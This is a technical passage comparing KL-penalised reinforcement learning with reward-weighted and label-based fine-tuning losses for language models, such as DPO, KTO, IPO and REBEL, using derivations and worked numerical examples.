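Rejection fine-tuning has no KL coefficient β. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that the divergence penalty is only implicit, in the limited number of training rounds. This limit matters because a policy that exactly minimises the loss on a finite dataset only repeats the completions in it, and can be much further from the base model than the target is. The formula for the target does not determine when to stop training, so this is a practical judgment.

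### Filtered data as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg argue that supervised training on filtered data already optimises an RL objective, though loosely. The argument starts by writing expected reward under the policy as an average over the base model's completions:

E_π[r] = E_π0[ π(y)/π0(y) · r(y) ]

This requires the base model to give some probability to everything the policy writes. For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x, with equality only at x = 1. Applying the inequality to the ratio π/π0, with rewards that are never negative, gives

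E_π[r] ≥ E_π0[ r(y) · log π(y) ] + constant

With 0/1 rewards, the first term on the right is the base model's success rate times the average log-likelihood of the accepted completions. So rejection fine-tuning raises a lower bound on plain expected reward, which has no KL penalty.

At the start of training, π equals π0, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and the bound is exact. The bound also has the same gradient as expected reward at this point, so the first small step of rejection fine-tuning follows the policy gradient. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) derives that the two gradients match for freshly sampled completions, up to a factor equal to the fraction of completions that passed.

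The bound gets looser as the policy moves away. Qin and Springenberg illustrate the consequence with a choice between two levers. The right lever always pays 1, the left pays 1 half the time, and the base policy pulls each equally often. Writing the bound with its constant included gives these values:

| Probability of pulling right | True expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
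| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | minus infinity |

The bound is highest when the probability of a right pull is 2/3, and supervised training stops there, with an expected reward of 5/6. The filter keeps every left pull that paid and discards those that didn't, which removes the evidence that the left lever is unreliable. Collecting new data from the trained policy and filtering again would double the odds of a right pull each time, raising its probability to 4/5, then 8/9, and eventually close to 1. With a deterministic checker of whole completions, a second round of exact filtering would change nothing, because all the remaining completions already pass.

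Qin and Springenberg propose an importance-weighted loss that weights each accepted example by q(y)/π0(y), where q is a distribution they choose. The bound tightens as q approaches the current policy, and in the lever example training now finds the right lever. The weights also have higher variance, which they control by clipping and by using a lagged copy of the policy for q. Their language-model experiment departs further from the theory. Another company's model, Gemini Flash, wrote the solutions, and its probabilities were unavailable, so they substituted the probabilities of the model they were about to train. The accuracy gains they report are hard to attribute to the tighter bound, because the ratios in the loss are not the ones the bound requires.

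Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, study a related method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each example by the policy's current probability of it. They prove that this gives a tighter bound than plain supervised training. But they also find that examples that are already likely get more weight and become likelier, so fewer examples matter over time and the policy drifts. To counter this, they add 0.05 times KL(π0, π) to the loss. With 10,000 medical training questions, LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with plain supervised training, fell to 29.2% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, and rose to 42.0% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning plus the KL term. With 100,000 questions, the KL term helped much less, raising Dynamic Fine-Tuning's accuracy from 38.1% to 40.0%. Adding a KL penalty to plain supervised training did not help at either size, so the penalty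 seems to be useful mainly for limiting the effects of the reweighting.

### Uneven weights over a few samples

The formulas so far average over all completions, but a training run has perhaps four or sixteen per prompt. A common measure of what this costs is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise estimate. For four completions with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, it is 3.8 at β = 1 and 1.3 at β = 0.1. At the smaller β, training mostly imitates the best of the four.

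Since Z is unknown, a simple approach is to divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its group, so that the weights for every prompt add up to 1. This changes the target distribution. In a group of n, a completion's normalised weight is at most 1, which is n times what it would be under equal weights. Averaged over many groups, training therefore fits a distribution that gives no completion more than n times its base-model probability, so its KL from the base model is at most log n. For groups of four, this limit is 1.39 nats, however small β is.

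If the base model solves a prompt one time in five, the exact target at β = 0.1 succeeds 99.98% of the time. But 41% of groups of four completions contain no correct one, and each failure in those groups gets a weight of 1/4. The policy therefore learns to imitate failures, and the distribution it fits succeeds only 59% of the time. Rejection fine-tuning avoids this by ignoring groups with no correct completion.

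The effective sample size can also be misleading for such groups. Four failures have equal weights and so an effective sample size of 4, although they contain no information about how to succeed. The measure is computed only from the sampled completions, so it can be high even when none of them is good.

One could instead leave the weights unnormalised, though prompts would then count unequally. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because large ones sometimes made the gradients explode. With β = 0.1 and a cap of 20, all completions with an advantage of 0.3 or more get the same weight, so the capped target no longer favours the best completions over the merely good ones.

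### The cost of a distant target

If the base model never samples a particular completion, the loss has no term for it. The completion's probability may still rise because the network shares parameters across similar texts, but no training example directly raises it.

The number of samples needed to avoid this problem grows roughly as exp(KL(π*, π0)). A typical completion from the target has a log-ratio near that KL, so the base model produces it about exp(KL) times less often. For a large sample with exact weights, the effective sample size is at most exp(−KL(π*, π0)) times the number of completions. This is because the effective fraction of the sample equals 1 divided by the average of π*/π0 over the target's completions. That average is at least exp(KL), since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average.

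For a checker with 0/1 rewards and a very small β, the KL is log(1/p), so exp(KL) is 1/p, the average number of attempts needed for one success. A target 6.9 nats away needs about a thousand completions for each one that passes, and a target 20 nats away needs about 485 million.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, argues that reward-weighted training usually requires some ordinary supervised training first, because the effective sample size otherwise collapses. In a demonstration with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with thinking mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.6% of outputs on mathematics problems contained a readable answer. In 99.2% of groups every completion earned the same reward, which left little signal for training. Turning thinking off and doubling the limit raised the share of readable answers to 85% and lowered the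 share of groups with identical rewards to 60%. Fan attributes the failure to poor overlap between sampler and target, which is fair because the sampling settings are mathematically part of π0. However, the overlap was probably poor because the outputs ended before reaching an answer, and changing the sampling settings was the remedy, with no extra supervised training.

Drawing new completions from the updated policy reduces the number of samples needed to approach a distant target. This works best when the reward gives partial credit, such as for the fraction of tests a program passes, because each round then needs only completions slightly better than the last. With 0/1 rewards and a success rate of one in a thousand, the first success still takes about a thousand attempts. Fresh samples also matter more for methods that use only positive weights. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out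 that without negative examples, the policy stays near the one that generated its samples, which limits how far it can progress before resampling.

Resampling from the latest policy applies the weights exp(r/β) to that policy instead of the base model, so the anchor of the penalty moves and the reward accumulates over rounds. Peng and colleagues slow this by training on stored data from many past policies, which makes the anchor a mixture of those policies.

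To keep the anchor at the base model, one can multiply each weight by π0(y)/πk(y), where πk is the policy that produced the sample. This correction is exact on average but very noisy for long texts. If a text's log-probability has risen by 5 nats in total, which is modest for 500 tokens, the ratio is about 1/150, and completions with slightly different shifts get very different weights. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses separate KL coefficients for the current sampler and a fixed reference model. If the base model's share of the total penalty is a, the correction becomes (π0/πk)^a. With a = 0.1, the factor of 1/150 becomes about 0.6. This makes training far easier, but the anchor now moves part of the way with the policy.

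### What the claimed equivalence proves

Fan claims more broadly that KL-regularised RL is equivalent to reward-weighted supervised training, and proves two propositions in support. The first is that the penalised objective has π* as its unique optimum. The second is that, for a fixed prompt, maximising the likelihood of base-model samples weighted by exp(r/β) minimises KL(π*, π). Both propositions are correct, and Peng and colleagues had already derived the corresponding results for control problems in 2019.

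Together they show that the two procedures have the same target. Showing that they also have the same solution requires assuming that the model can represent π* and that training reaches it. Fan assumes only that the base model gives positive probability to whatever the policy writes. The variable-name example satisfies this assumption and still leads to success rates of 50% and 96%.

Fan extends the result to PPO, the standard policy-gradient method, without proof. Fan states that PPO and reward-weighted training are "instances of the same forward-KL projection", meaning that both minimise KL(π*, π). This is wrong for the objective itself, since maximising penalised reward within a restricted class minimises KL(π, π*). Fan also writes that the updates share the weight exp(reward/β), but the policy gradient weights each completion by its penalised reward, usually minus a baseline. This weight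 can be negative, and it changes as the policy changes.

Fan acknowledges that practical algorithms need not be identical or reach π*, and sets aside the details of PPO and GRPO, which optimise approximations to the penalised objective. The proof also does not account for the finite groups, capped weights and outdated samplers of a real run. The practical loss drops Z, which is harmless for a single prompt but changes the relative weight of each prompt when the loss sums over many.

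The experiments fit this narrower reading. Using Qwen3-4B and three random seeds, Fan measured the cosine between parameter updates in the last two layers, which is 1 when the updates point in the same direction and 0 when their directions have no overlap. With samples kept close to the reference model, PPO and GRPO had a cosine of 1.000, but two policy-gradient methods that start from the same samples should agree almost regardless of the theory. GRPO and reward-weighted supervised training, the pair that tests the equivalence, had a cosine of only 0.11 to 0.20 with these samples, and −0.48 to 0.44 with samples further from the reference model.

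The choice of weights is a more likely cause of the low figures than the one Fan gives, a difference between token-level and sequence-level learning signals. GRPO lowers the probability of below-average completions, while reward-weighted likelihood trains the model to imitate every completion to some degree. The paper's supervised loss multiplies the log-likelihood of the whole completion by one weight, just as a sequence-level policy gradient does.

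Fan also compared accuracy on 256 mathematics problems. A reward-weighted method solved 106, supervised training on answers solved 100, and GRPO solved 97, with one training run each. The 95% interval for the gap between the reward-weighted model and the strongest standard method ran from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points. The reward-weighted method drew its samples from the policy being trained, whereas the proposition describes a loss on fixed samples from the base model, so even a clear result would not have tested that loss.

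## Losses that treat rewards as labels

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and multiplying by β gives an equation that holds for every completion of a prompt:

β · log( π*(y) / π0(y) ) = r(y) − β · log Z

The left side is the classifier score s from the background section, computed for the target. A policy therefore equals π* exactly when its score for each completion is that completion's reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. So one can aim at π* by fitting scores to rewards, without the exponential weights of the previous section. The obstacle is the unknown constant, β · log Z. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, it takes these values:

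| Base model's success rate | β · log Z | Score of a correct completion | Score of a wrong completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.97 |

A correct completion always scores 1 more than a wrong one, but the level moves with the difficulty of the prompt.

The losses below differ mainly in how they remove or replace β · log Z. Each has π* as its minimiser only if every completion that the base model can generate has a nonzero chance of appearing in the data (full support) and the policy can represent π*. Most also require the labels or a threshold to meet certain conditions.

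### Pairs of completions

Subtracting the equation for one completion from the equation for another removes the constant:

s(y) − s(y′) = r(y) − r(y′)

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines this with the Bradley–Terry model of human choice. In that model, a labeller prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). For a pair in which the labeller preferred yw to yl, the loss is

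−log σ( s(yw) − s(yl) )

Suppose that a fraction q of labellers prefer y to y′, and let d be the score of y minus the score of y′. The average loss is −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log σ(−d), and its derivative is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = q. If q follows the Bradley–Terry model, the d that minimises the loss is the true difference in reward, and the policy is π*. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) likewise states that DPO and KL-penalised RL have the same optimal policies when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preference data perfectly.

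If seven labellers in ten prefer y, the optimal score difference is log(7/3) = 0.85, so at β = 0.1 the two log-ratios differ by 8.5 nats. The score difference depends entirely on how often labellers disagree. DPO therefore needs labels that are random with the right probabilities, and if labellers are unanimous, the score difference has no finite optimum.

### Groups with soft labels

When a reward model has already scored the completions, a loss can use the rewards directly instead of reducing them to preferences. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem of identifying which of K shuffled completions came from π*, given their rewards, when the other K − 1 came from the base model. The probability that completion i is the one from π* is exp(r_i/α) divided by the sum of these exponentials over the group,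 where α is the KL coefficient of the target. The paper's first loss, InfoNCA, uses these probabilities as soft labels and minimises the cross-entropy between them and the softmax of the policy's scores. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax, so Z again drops out.

For rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and α = 0.1, the labels are 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 and 0.00. All four predictions start at 0.25. The first update therefore raises only the best completion's score relative to the others. It pushes down the completion with reward 0.8 because its label is below 0.25.

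At the minimum, the scores equal r/α plus a constant. The theorem assumes that the score is the plain log-ratio, but the practical loss multiplies the log-ratio by β. The log-ratio must therefore equal r/(αβ) plus a constant, which makes the policy's effective KL coefficient αβ. For example, if α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the effective coefficient is 0.01.

Small groups do less harm here than in reward-weighted likelihood, because the same scores, r/α + constant, match the soft labels in every group, whatever its size. If all four completions in a group fail, each gets a label of 0.25. A policy that gives the four equal scores then gets no gradient from them, so it doesn't learn to imitate the failures.

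With K = 2 and α close to zero, the soft labels become 1 and 0 and InfoNCA turns into DPO. Both losses depend only on differences between scores, so they can fall while the preferred completion becomes less likely, if the other completion loses probability faster. Chen and colleagues report that this often happens in DPO training.

The second loss, NCA, also determines the level of the score. It classifies one completion at a time as coming from π* or from the base model, with even prior odds. The correct log-odds are log(π*/π0) = r/α − log Z, so Z now has to be estimated, which the loss does by averaging exp(r/α) over the group. This estimate brings back the small-group problem. When the score is the plain log-ratio, NCA averaged over many groups has the same solution as reward-weighted likelihood with group-normalised weights, so it gives the same 59% success rate in the earlier example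 with groups of four.

### Single completions and a threshold

Much real feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one completion, with nothing to compare it to. The natural loss is then logistic with a threshold δ:

−log σ(s − δ) for a thumbs-up, −log σ(δ − s) for a thumbs-down

If users approve of y with probability σ(r(y)), the loss is lowest when s − δ = r(y). This agrees with π* only if the threshold δ equals −β · log Z, which varies from prompt to prompt. If all prompts share one threshold, there is generally no probability distribution whose scores fit the labels exactly, so the trained model can only fit them approximately.

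Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, justify such a loss by way of DPO. For any two scores a and b,

−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

because (1 + e^(−a)) · (1 + e^b) equals 1 + e^(−(a−b)) plus two positive terms. Classifying the chosen completion as good and the rejected one as bad therefore minimises an upper bound on the DPO loss. Subtracting δ from both scores keeps the bound valid, and the midpoint between the two scores makes it tightest. In practice, Jung and colleagues set δ halfway between the average score of thumbs-up examples and that of thumbs-down examples, using a moving average over training.

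Minimising an upper bound on a loss can give a different result from minimising the loss itself. Suppose that labellers always compare the same two completions, A and B, whose rewards differ by 1, so that A wins 73% of the time. DPO's loss is lowest when their scores also differ by 1. The single-completion loss instead treats A as "good" 73% of the time and B as "good" 27% of the time. It is lowest when A scores 1 above the threshold and B scores 1 below it, a difference of 2, so the policy ends at the target for half the intended β.

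Jung and colleagues also consider the case where good and bad examples come from different prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, its thumbs-up examples are mostly about writing and its thumbs-down examples mostly about code. They weight each thumbs-down example by how frequent its kind of prompt is among thumbs-up examples relative to thumbs-down ones, a ratio they estimate with a small classifier. This balances the labels within each kind of prompt, so that a prompt's difficulty no longer shifts its scores, but the weighting is still only a substitute for β · log Z.

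Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, chose a threshold for psychological reasons. Prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and KTO's reference point is β · KL(π, π0). This choice also has a mathematical appeal that is easy to check. At the optimum, the KL is the average reward under π* divided by β, minus log Z. Subtracting β times the KL from the score gives

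s(y) − β · KL(π*, π0) = r(y) − (average reward under π*)

The term β · log Z disappears, and the completion's log-ratio is compared with the policy's average log-ratio, which is the KL. Sampling from the policy to estimate the KL is slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's completion, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. All the examples in the batch share this estimate, and no gradient flows through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased.

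KTO's loss is 1 − σ(u) for a good completion and σ(u) for a bad one, where u is the score minus the threshold. Because this loss has no logarithm, even a perfect threshold wouldn't make π* its minimiser. If a fraction q of users approve, the average loss is q + (1 − 2q) · σ(u). With the threshold held fixed, this is lowest at u = +∞ when q is above one half and at u = −∞ when q is below one half, so approval rates of 51% and 99% have the same optimum.

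Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this preference for the majority as an advantage. They prove that, on contradictory comparisons, DPO's optimal policy can favour the answer that most people reject. For example, if 60% of labellers prefer A to B, β = 1, and the base model writes B nine times as often as A, the optimal policy still writes B six times as often. This is a fair criticism of DPO's goal, but not of how well DPO reaches it, because the KL-penalised optimum is meant to weigh the base model's probabilities against the reward. In their ablation, restoring the logarithm lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 11 points, so a loss further from the KL-penalised problem did better there.

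### The logistic loss with deterministic labels

An automatic checker gives the same completion the same verdict every time. Its labels are not random, and this changes what the logistic loss is fitting. Take one prompt with base success rate p, sample completions from the base model, label the correct ones 1 and the wrong ones 0, and use s = β · log ρ as the score, where ρ = π(y)/π0(y). Written out, the loss on each completion is

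log(1 + ρ^(−β)) if it is correct, log(1 + ρ^β) if it is wrong

For a wrong completion, the loss is zero when ρ = 0 and positive otherwise. It is therefore best never to write one.

For a correct completion, the loss is a convex and decreasing function of log ρ. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. So the average loss over the correct completions is at least the loss at their average log ρ. The logarithm is concave, and applying the inequality to it in the other direction shows that the average of log ρ is at most the log of the average ρ. Over the base model's correct completions, the average ρ is the policy's success rate divided by p, which is at most 1/p. Since the loss decreases as ρ increases, putting these steps together gives

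average loss over correct completions ≥ log(1 + p^β)

and the whole loss is at least p · log(1 + p^β). Reaching this bound requires a success rate of 1 and the same ρ for all correct completions. Only one policy satisfies both conditions, and that is the base model conditioned on success, with ρ = 1/p.

The coefficient β affects the lowest value of the loss, but the policy that attains it is the same for every positive β. A fixed threshold or a different weight on each class makes no difference either, because the same policy minimises both parts of the loss separately. Rejection fine-tuning has this solution too, and KL-penalised RL approaches it as β goes to zero. For p = 0.2:

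| β | Success rate, KL-penalised RL | Success rate, logistic loss | Classifier's probability that a correct completion is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.932 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1 | 0.54 |

The last column looks odd for a perfectly trained classifier because the scores of correct completions cannot exceed β · log 5. The policy can reduce the probability of wrong completions to zero, but it can raise the probability of correct ones at most fivefold.

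For π* to minimise the loss, the labels would need noise that nobody adds to a checker's output. At β = 0.25 and p = 0.2, the scores under π* are 0.38 for a correct completion and −0.62 for a wrong one, so a correct completion would need the label "good" 60% of the time and a wrong one 35%.

β still affects the path that training takes. The gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong completion's log-ratio is β · σ(s), which starts at β/2. It falls to a tenth of its initial size when the log-ratio reaches −2.9 at β = 1, but only at −29 when β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore makes the first steps smaller, although an optimiser such as Adam largely cancels this effect by rescaling gradients. It also makes the gradient shrink much more slowly as the policy moves away from the base model. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the final policy can depend strongly on β, although the minimiser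 doesn't.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues criticised how DPO handles unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward difference, so the optimal policy never writes y′, whatever the KL coefficient. The problem is common with finite data, because a few comparisons can look unanimous even when opinion is divided. If people prefer y 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that three comparisons all favour it. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) also criticises DPO and related methods for treating each label as certain, although human judgments vary.

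With pairs from a checker, DPO determines the policy even less fully than the single-completion loss does. If every pair has one correct and one wrong completion, the loss is zero for any policy that never writes a wrong completion and sometimes writes each of the correct ones, in whatever proportions.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage RL from human feedback should be less prone to overfitting than DPO, because a regularised reward model underfits the preference labels. Its rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

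### Squared losses

A squared loss has a finite optimum even when every label agrees. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first change the reward to the probability that people prefer a completion to a random one from the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. They write τ for the KL coefficient. Their loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), is

( log-ratio of yw − log-ratio of yl − 1/(2τ) )²

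*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the same loss on scores, where the constant becomes 1/2. The constant comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target for the difference in log-ratios is 1/τ in one order and 0 in the other, so the loss is lowest halfway between them, at 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1, the preferred completion's log-ratio should exceed its rival's by 5 nats, and a larger difference raises the loss. This loss provably has a single minimum, the KL-penalised optimum for the new reward, if the data and the base model have the same support.

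The change of reward matters for human preferences, since a win rate is not a Bradley–Terry reward, but it is harmless with a checker. Suppose a coin toss settles comparisons between two correct or two wrong completions. If a random completion is correct with probability p, a correct completion beats it with probability 1 − p/2, and a wrong one beats it with probability 1/2 − p/2. The difference is 1/2 for every p, so IPO with coefficient τ has the same target as 0/1 rewards with β = 2τ.

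When numerical rewards are available, the equation for π* can be fitted directly. REBEL, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* describes it, regresses the difference between two completions' scores on the difference between their rewards:

( [s(y) − s(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)] )²

The normalising constant Z cancels, as it does in DPO, but the labels no longer need to be random, because the regression target is the reward difference.

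The same paper generalises this in a method called KLPO. It starts from the squared residual ( s(y) − r(y) + c )², where c stands in for β · log Z, and treats c as a free parameter. For a given policy, the best c is the average of r − s over the completions. With completions from the sampler, and log-ratios taken against the sampler, this average is

c = (sampler's average reward) + β · KL(sampler, policy)

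The unknown normaliser has become c, a mean reward plus a KL term, and the remaining loss is the variance of r − s. The variance is zero only if r − s is constant, in which case the policy is π* for that sampler. On the prompt with p = 0.2 and β = 0.25, with the base model as sampler, c starts at 0.2. At the optimum, the KL is 1.66 nats and c reaches 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.66 = 0.62, which equals β · log Z in the first table.

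For a group of completions, the calculation amounts to subtracting the group's average of r − s, and REBEL is the same calculation written for pairs. With one completion per prompt, the average equals the only observation, so the loss is always zero. Other methods use a constant as the normaliser. SPPO, which learns from win rates, sets it to 1/2. A completion's average win rate against other samples from the same model is exactly 1/2, so this constant matches the first term of c but omits the KL term.

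KLPO can train on single completions by working token by token, but this changes the target. The token-level target multiplies each token's probability by exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is the gain in the sampler's expected reward from choosing that token. In the earlier example, method A succeeds 10% of the time and method B 60%. At β = 0.1, π* raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.60, leaving A at 0.40. With the same β and KL anchor, the token-level target multiplies B's odds by exp(0.5/0.1) = 148, which raises B's probability to 0.97 and leaves A at 0.03. The paper acknowledges this difference and leaves large-scale tests to future work.

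Z can also be a parameter trained along with the policy, as in relative trajectory balance, a squared loss from work on a class of generative models called GFlowNets. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss equals that of Trust-PCL, an older KL-penalised RL method, up to a constant factor. Trust-PCL's value for the starting state is β · log Z. An earlier paper had presented relative trajectory balance as an improvement on KL-penalised RL, which seemed to miss some peaks of a target built from 25 Gaussians. Deleu and colleagues trace the failure to a reward function that defined a different target. With the reward corrected, a simple policy-gradient method recovered the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance. If one of two supposedly equivalent methods does poorly, the reason may therefore be only that their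 targets differed.

The table below gives the exact minimisers for a prompt with p = 0.2, a deterministic checker and samples from the base model.

| Objective | Gap in log-ratio, correct minus wrong | Success rate | Proportions among correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised RL, β = 0.25 | 4 nats | 93% | as in the base model |
| InfoNCA, αβ = 0.25 | 4 nats | 93% | as in the base model |
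| REBEL or completion-level KLPO, β = 0.25 | 4 nats | 93% | as in the base model |
| IPO, τ = 0.125 | 4 nats | 93% | as in the base model |
| Logistic loss on single completions, any β | infinite | 100% | as in the base model |
| DPO on correct–wrong pairs, any β | infinite | 100% | not determined |

### REAL and the previous policy

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards as Labels*, apply a classification loss, REAL, to mathematics problems with a checker. The current policy writes eight completions per prompt. A completion's score, s̄, is its log-ratio against the policy that wrote it, divided by its number of tokens. With a temperature τ, which they set to 0.5, the loss is

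log( 1 + Σ exp(−s̄/τ) ) + log( 1 + Σ exp(s̄/τ) )

where the first sum runs over the correct completions and the second over the wrong ones. The 1 in each logarithm is exp(0), the contribution of an imaginary completion whose score is fixed at zero. Zhai and colleagues call it an anchor. It makes the first term fall as correct completions rise above zero and the second fall as wrong ones drop below it. Without the anchors, the loss would depend only on the gaps between correct and wrong scores, and it could improve while both were falling, as in DPO. They also test plain binary cross-entropy on each s̄/τ.

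REAL uses log-ratios and a temperature, as KL-penalised RL does, but its optimum is different, partly because its loss does not include the base model. The reference is the policy that produced the latest batch, so all scores return to zero after every four updates, and nothing limits how far the policy drifts from the base model over many batches.

The labels are also deterministic, so lowering a wrong completion's score always reduces the loss. The temperature sets no finite gap between correct and wrong completions, for the same reason that β sets none in the hard-label case. When Zhai and colleagues added a KL penalty as a separate term, accuracy barely changed. They argue that REAL does not need one because the loss limits the weight on each completion.

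Length normalisation also separates REAL from π*, which has a single β for all lengths. Since s̄/τ is the log-ratio divided by τ times the number of tokens, REAL's equivalent of β is 0.02 for a completion of 100 tokens and 0.002 for one of 1,000. Minimising the cross-entropy version exactly over samples from a fixed sampler therefore favours shorter correct completions. The probability of a correct 100-token completion rises by nearly ten times the factor of a correct 1,000-token one, because a given rise in log-probability adds ten times as much to the shorter completion's score. This minimum is neither π* nor the sampler conditioned on success, but four updates per batch stop far short of it, so the bias towards short answers may be small in practice.

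### Completions outside the data

The assumption of full support fails for any finite dataset, and losses on log-ratios don't stop probability from moving to completions missing from the data. Suppose a dataset contains only two completions of a prompt, A and B, each with base probability 0.001, and training reaches the desired gap by lowering B's probability and leaving A's unchanged. The other 99.9% of the probability could stay where it was, or it could all move to a string of gibberish that the base model writes once in a billion attempts. DPO, IPO, REBEL and the threshold losses would have the same value in both cases, because A's score is the same in both, and so is B's.

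KL-penalised RL would treat the two cases differently because it samples from the policy. It would draw the gibberish almost at once and subtract β times a log-ratio of about 20.7 nats from the gibberish's reward. The KL penalty in the derivation of DPO covers every completion the policy might write. The DPO loss gives the same protection only if the data also cover those completions, which is why Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues need the support condition in their proof.

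A policy that starts at the base model is unlikely to jump to gibberish, because training changes it gradually, but milder shifts toward bad text do occur. When DPO lowers the probability of both completions in a pair, the lost probability has to go to text that nobody has graded. NCA keeps the preferred completion's probability from falling but leaves most of the distribution unconstrained. REAL addresses the problem more directly by drawing fresh completions from the latest policy, so text that has become likely is soon sampled and labelled.

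Another approach is to change the penalty. Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to regularise with the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio ρ instead of its logarithm. If one adds half the base model's average of (ρ − 1)² to the KL, the equation for the optimum becomes

β · (log ρ + ρ) = r(y) − constant

If a very rare completion has a reward 1 higher than all the others and β = 0.1, the KL penalty alone would let its probability grow by a factor of about 22,000, while the combined penalty allows a factor of about 9. An overestimated reward on a completion that rarely appears in the data can therefore do far less damage under the combined penalty. A completion that never appears in the data still contributes nothing to the loss.

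## When the two kinds of training make the same update

Training usually stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. Two losses with different minima can still produce the same updates for a while, and they often do when the completions are freshly sampled from the current policy. The updates become less similar as the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples. Their similarity also depends on how the code estimates the KL penalty.

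### A squared loss with the gradient of RL

Let s(y) again stand for β · log(π(y)/π0(y)), and let c be any constant for the prompt. The squared loss on one completion is

L = ( s(y) − r(y) + c )² / (2β)

The policy enters only through s, whose gradient is β · ∇ log π(y), so

∇L = ( s(y) − r(y) + c ) · ∇ log π(y)

When the penalty is included in the reward, KL-penalised RL multiplies ∇ log π(y) by r(y) − s(y) − b, where b is the baseline, and takes a gradient ascent step. Training on the squared loss takes a gradient descent step. If b = c, the two steps are identical for every completion, not only on average. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* states the identity for a penalty measured against the sampler, but the algebra is the same for a penalty measured against the base model.

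The identity requires completions from the current policy and a squared loss that treats those completions as fixed data. The constant c then has no effect on the average step, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The normaliser Z, which is a major difficulty on fixed datasets, drops out. The same algebra links two methods from earlier sections. With two completions per prompt, RL with a leave-one-out baseline weights each completion by its penalised reward minus the other's. REBEL's squared loss on pairs gives the same weights up to a constant factor.

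The two-completion example from the background section provides a check. The base model writes B 10% of the time, only B earns a reward of 1, and β = 1. The policy now writes B 50% of the time, above the target of 23%. Suppose the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of B. The scores are 1.61 for B and −0.59 for A, so with c = 0 the residuals are 0.61 and −0.59. Raising the log-odds raises log π(B) at a rate of 0.5 and lowers log π(A) at the same rate. The average gradient of the squared loss is therefore 0.5 · 0.61 · 0.5 + 0.5 · (−0.59) · (−0.5) = 0.30. Differentiating the penalised objective directly gives −0.30. Gradient descent on the loss and gradient ascent on the objective therefore lower the log-odds of B equally fast.

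### Samples from an older policy

Now let the completions come from a sampler μ that lags behind the policy. RL corrects for the lag by multiplying each term by the importance ratio w = π(y)/μ(y), and the regression does not. Averaged over the sampler's completions, the downhill gradients are

KL-penalised RL: E[ w · (s − r + c) · ∇ log π ]

squared loss: E[ (s − r + c) · ∇ log π ]

Suppose the samples in the example still come from the base model. With the ratios, which are 5 for B and 0.56 for A, RL's gradient is still 0.30 for any c. The squared loss gives a gradient of 0.29 at c = 0, 0.23 at c = β · log Z = 0.16, and −0.11 at c = 1, which points the wrong way.

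The squared loss is still valid without the ratio w. If c is right and the policy fits every reward exactly, all the residuals are zero under any sampler, so the minimum stays at π*. RL code that omits the ratio in effect runs this regression with its baseline as c, and the choice of baseline then affects the expected update as well as the noise.

Some lag is hard to avoid. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* explains that in asynchronous training, workers keep generating text with the last checkpoint they received while the trainer continues updating the model. Even when the parameters are identical, the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities because they use different numerical routines.

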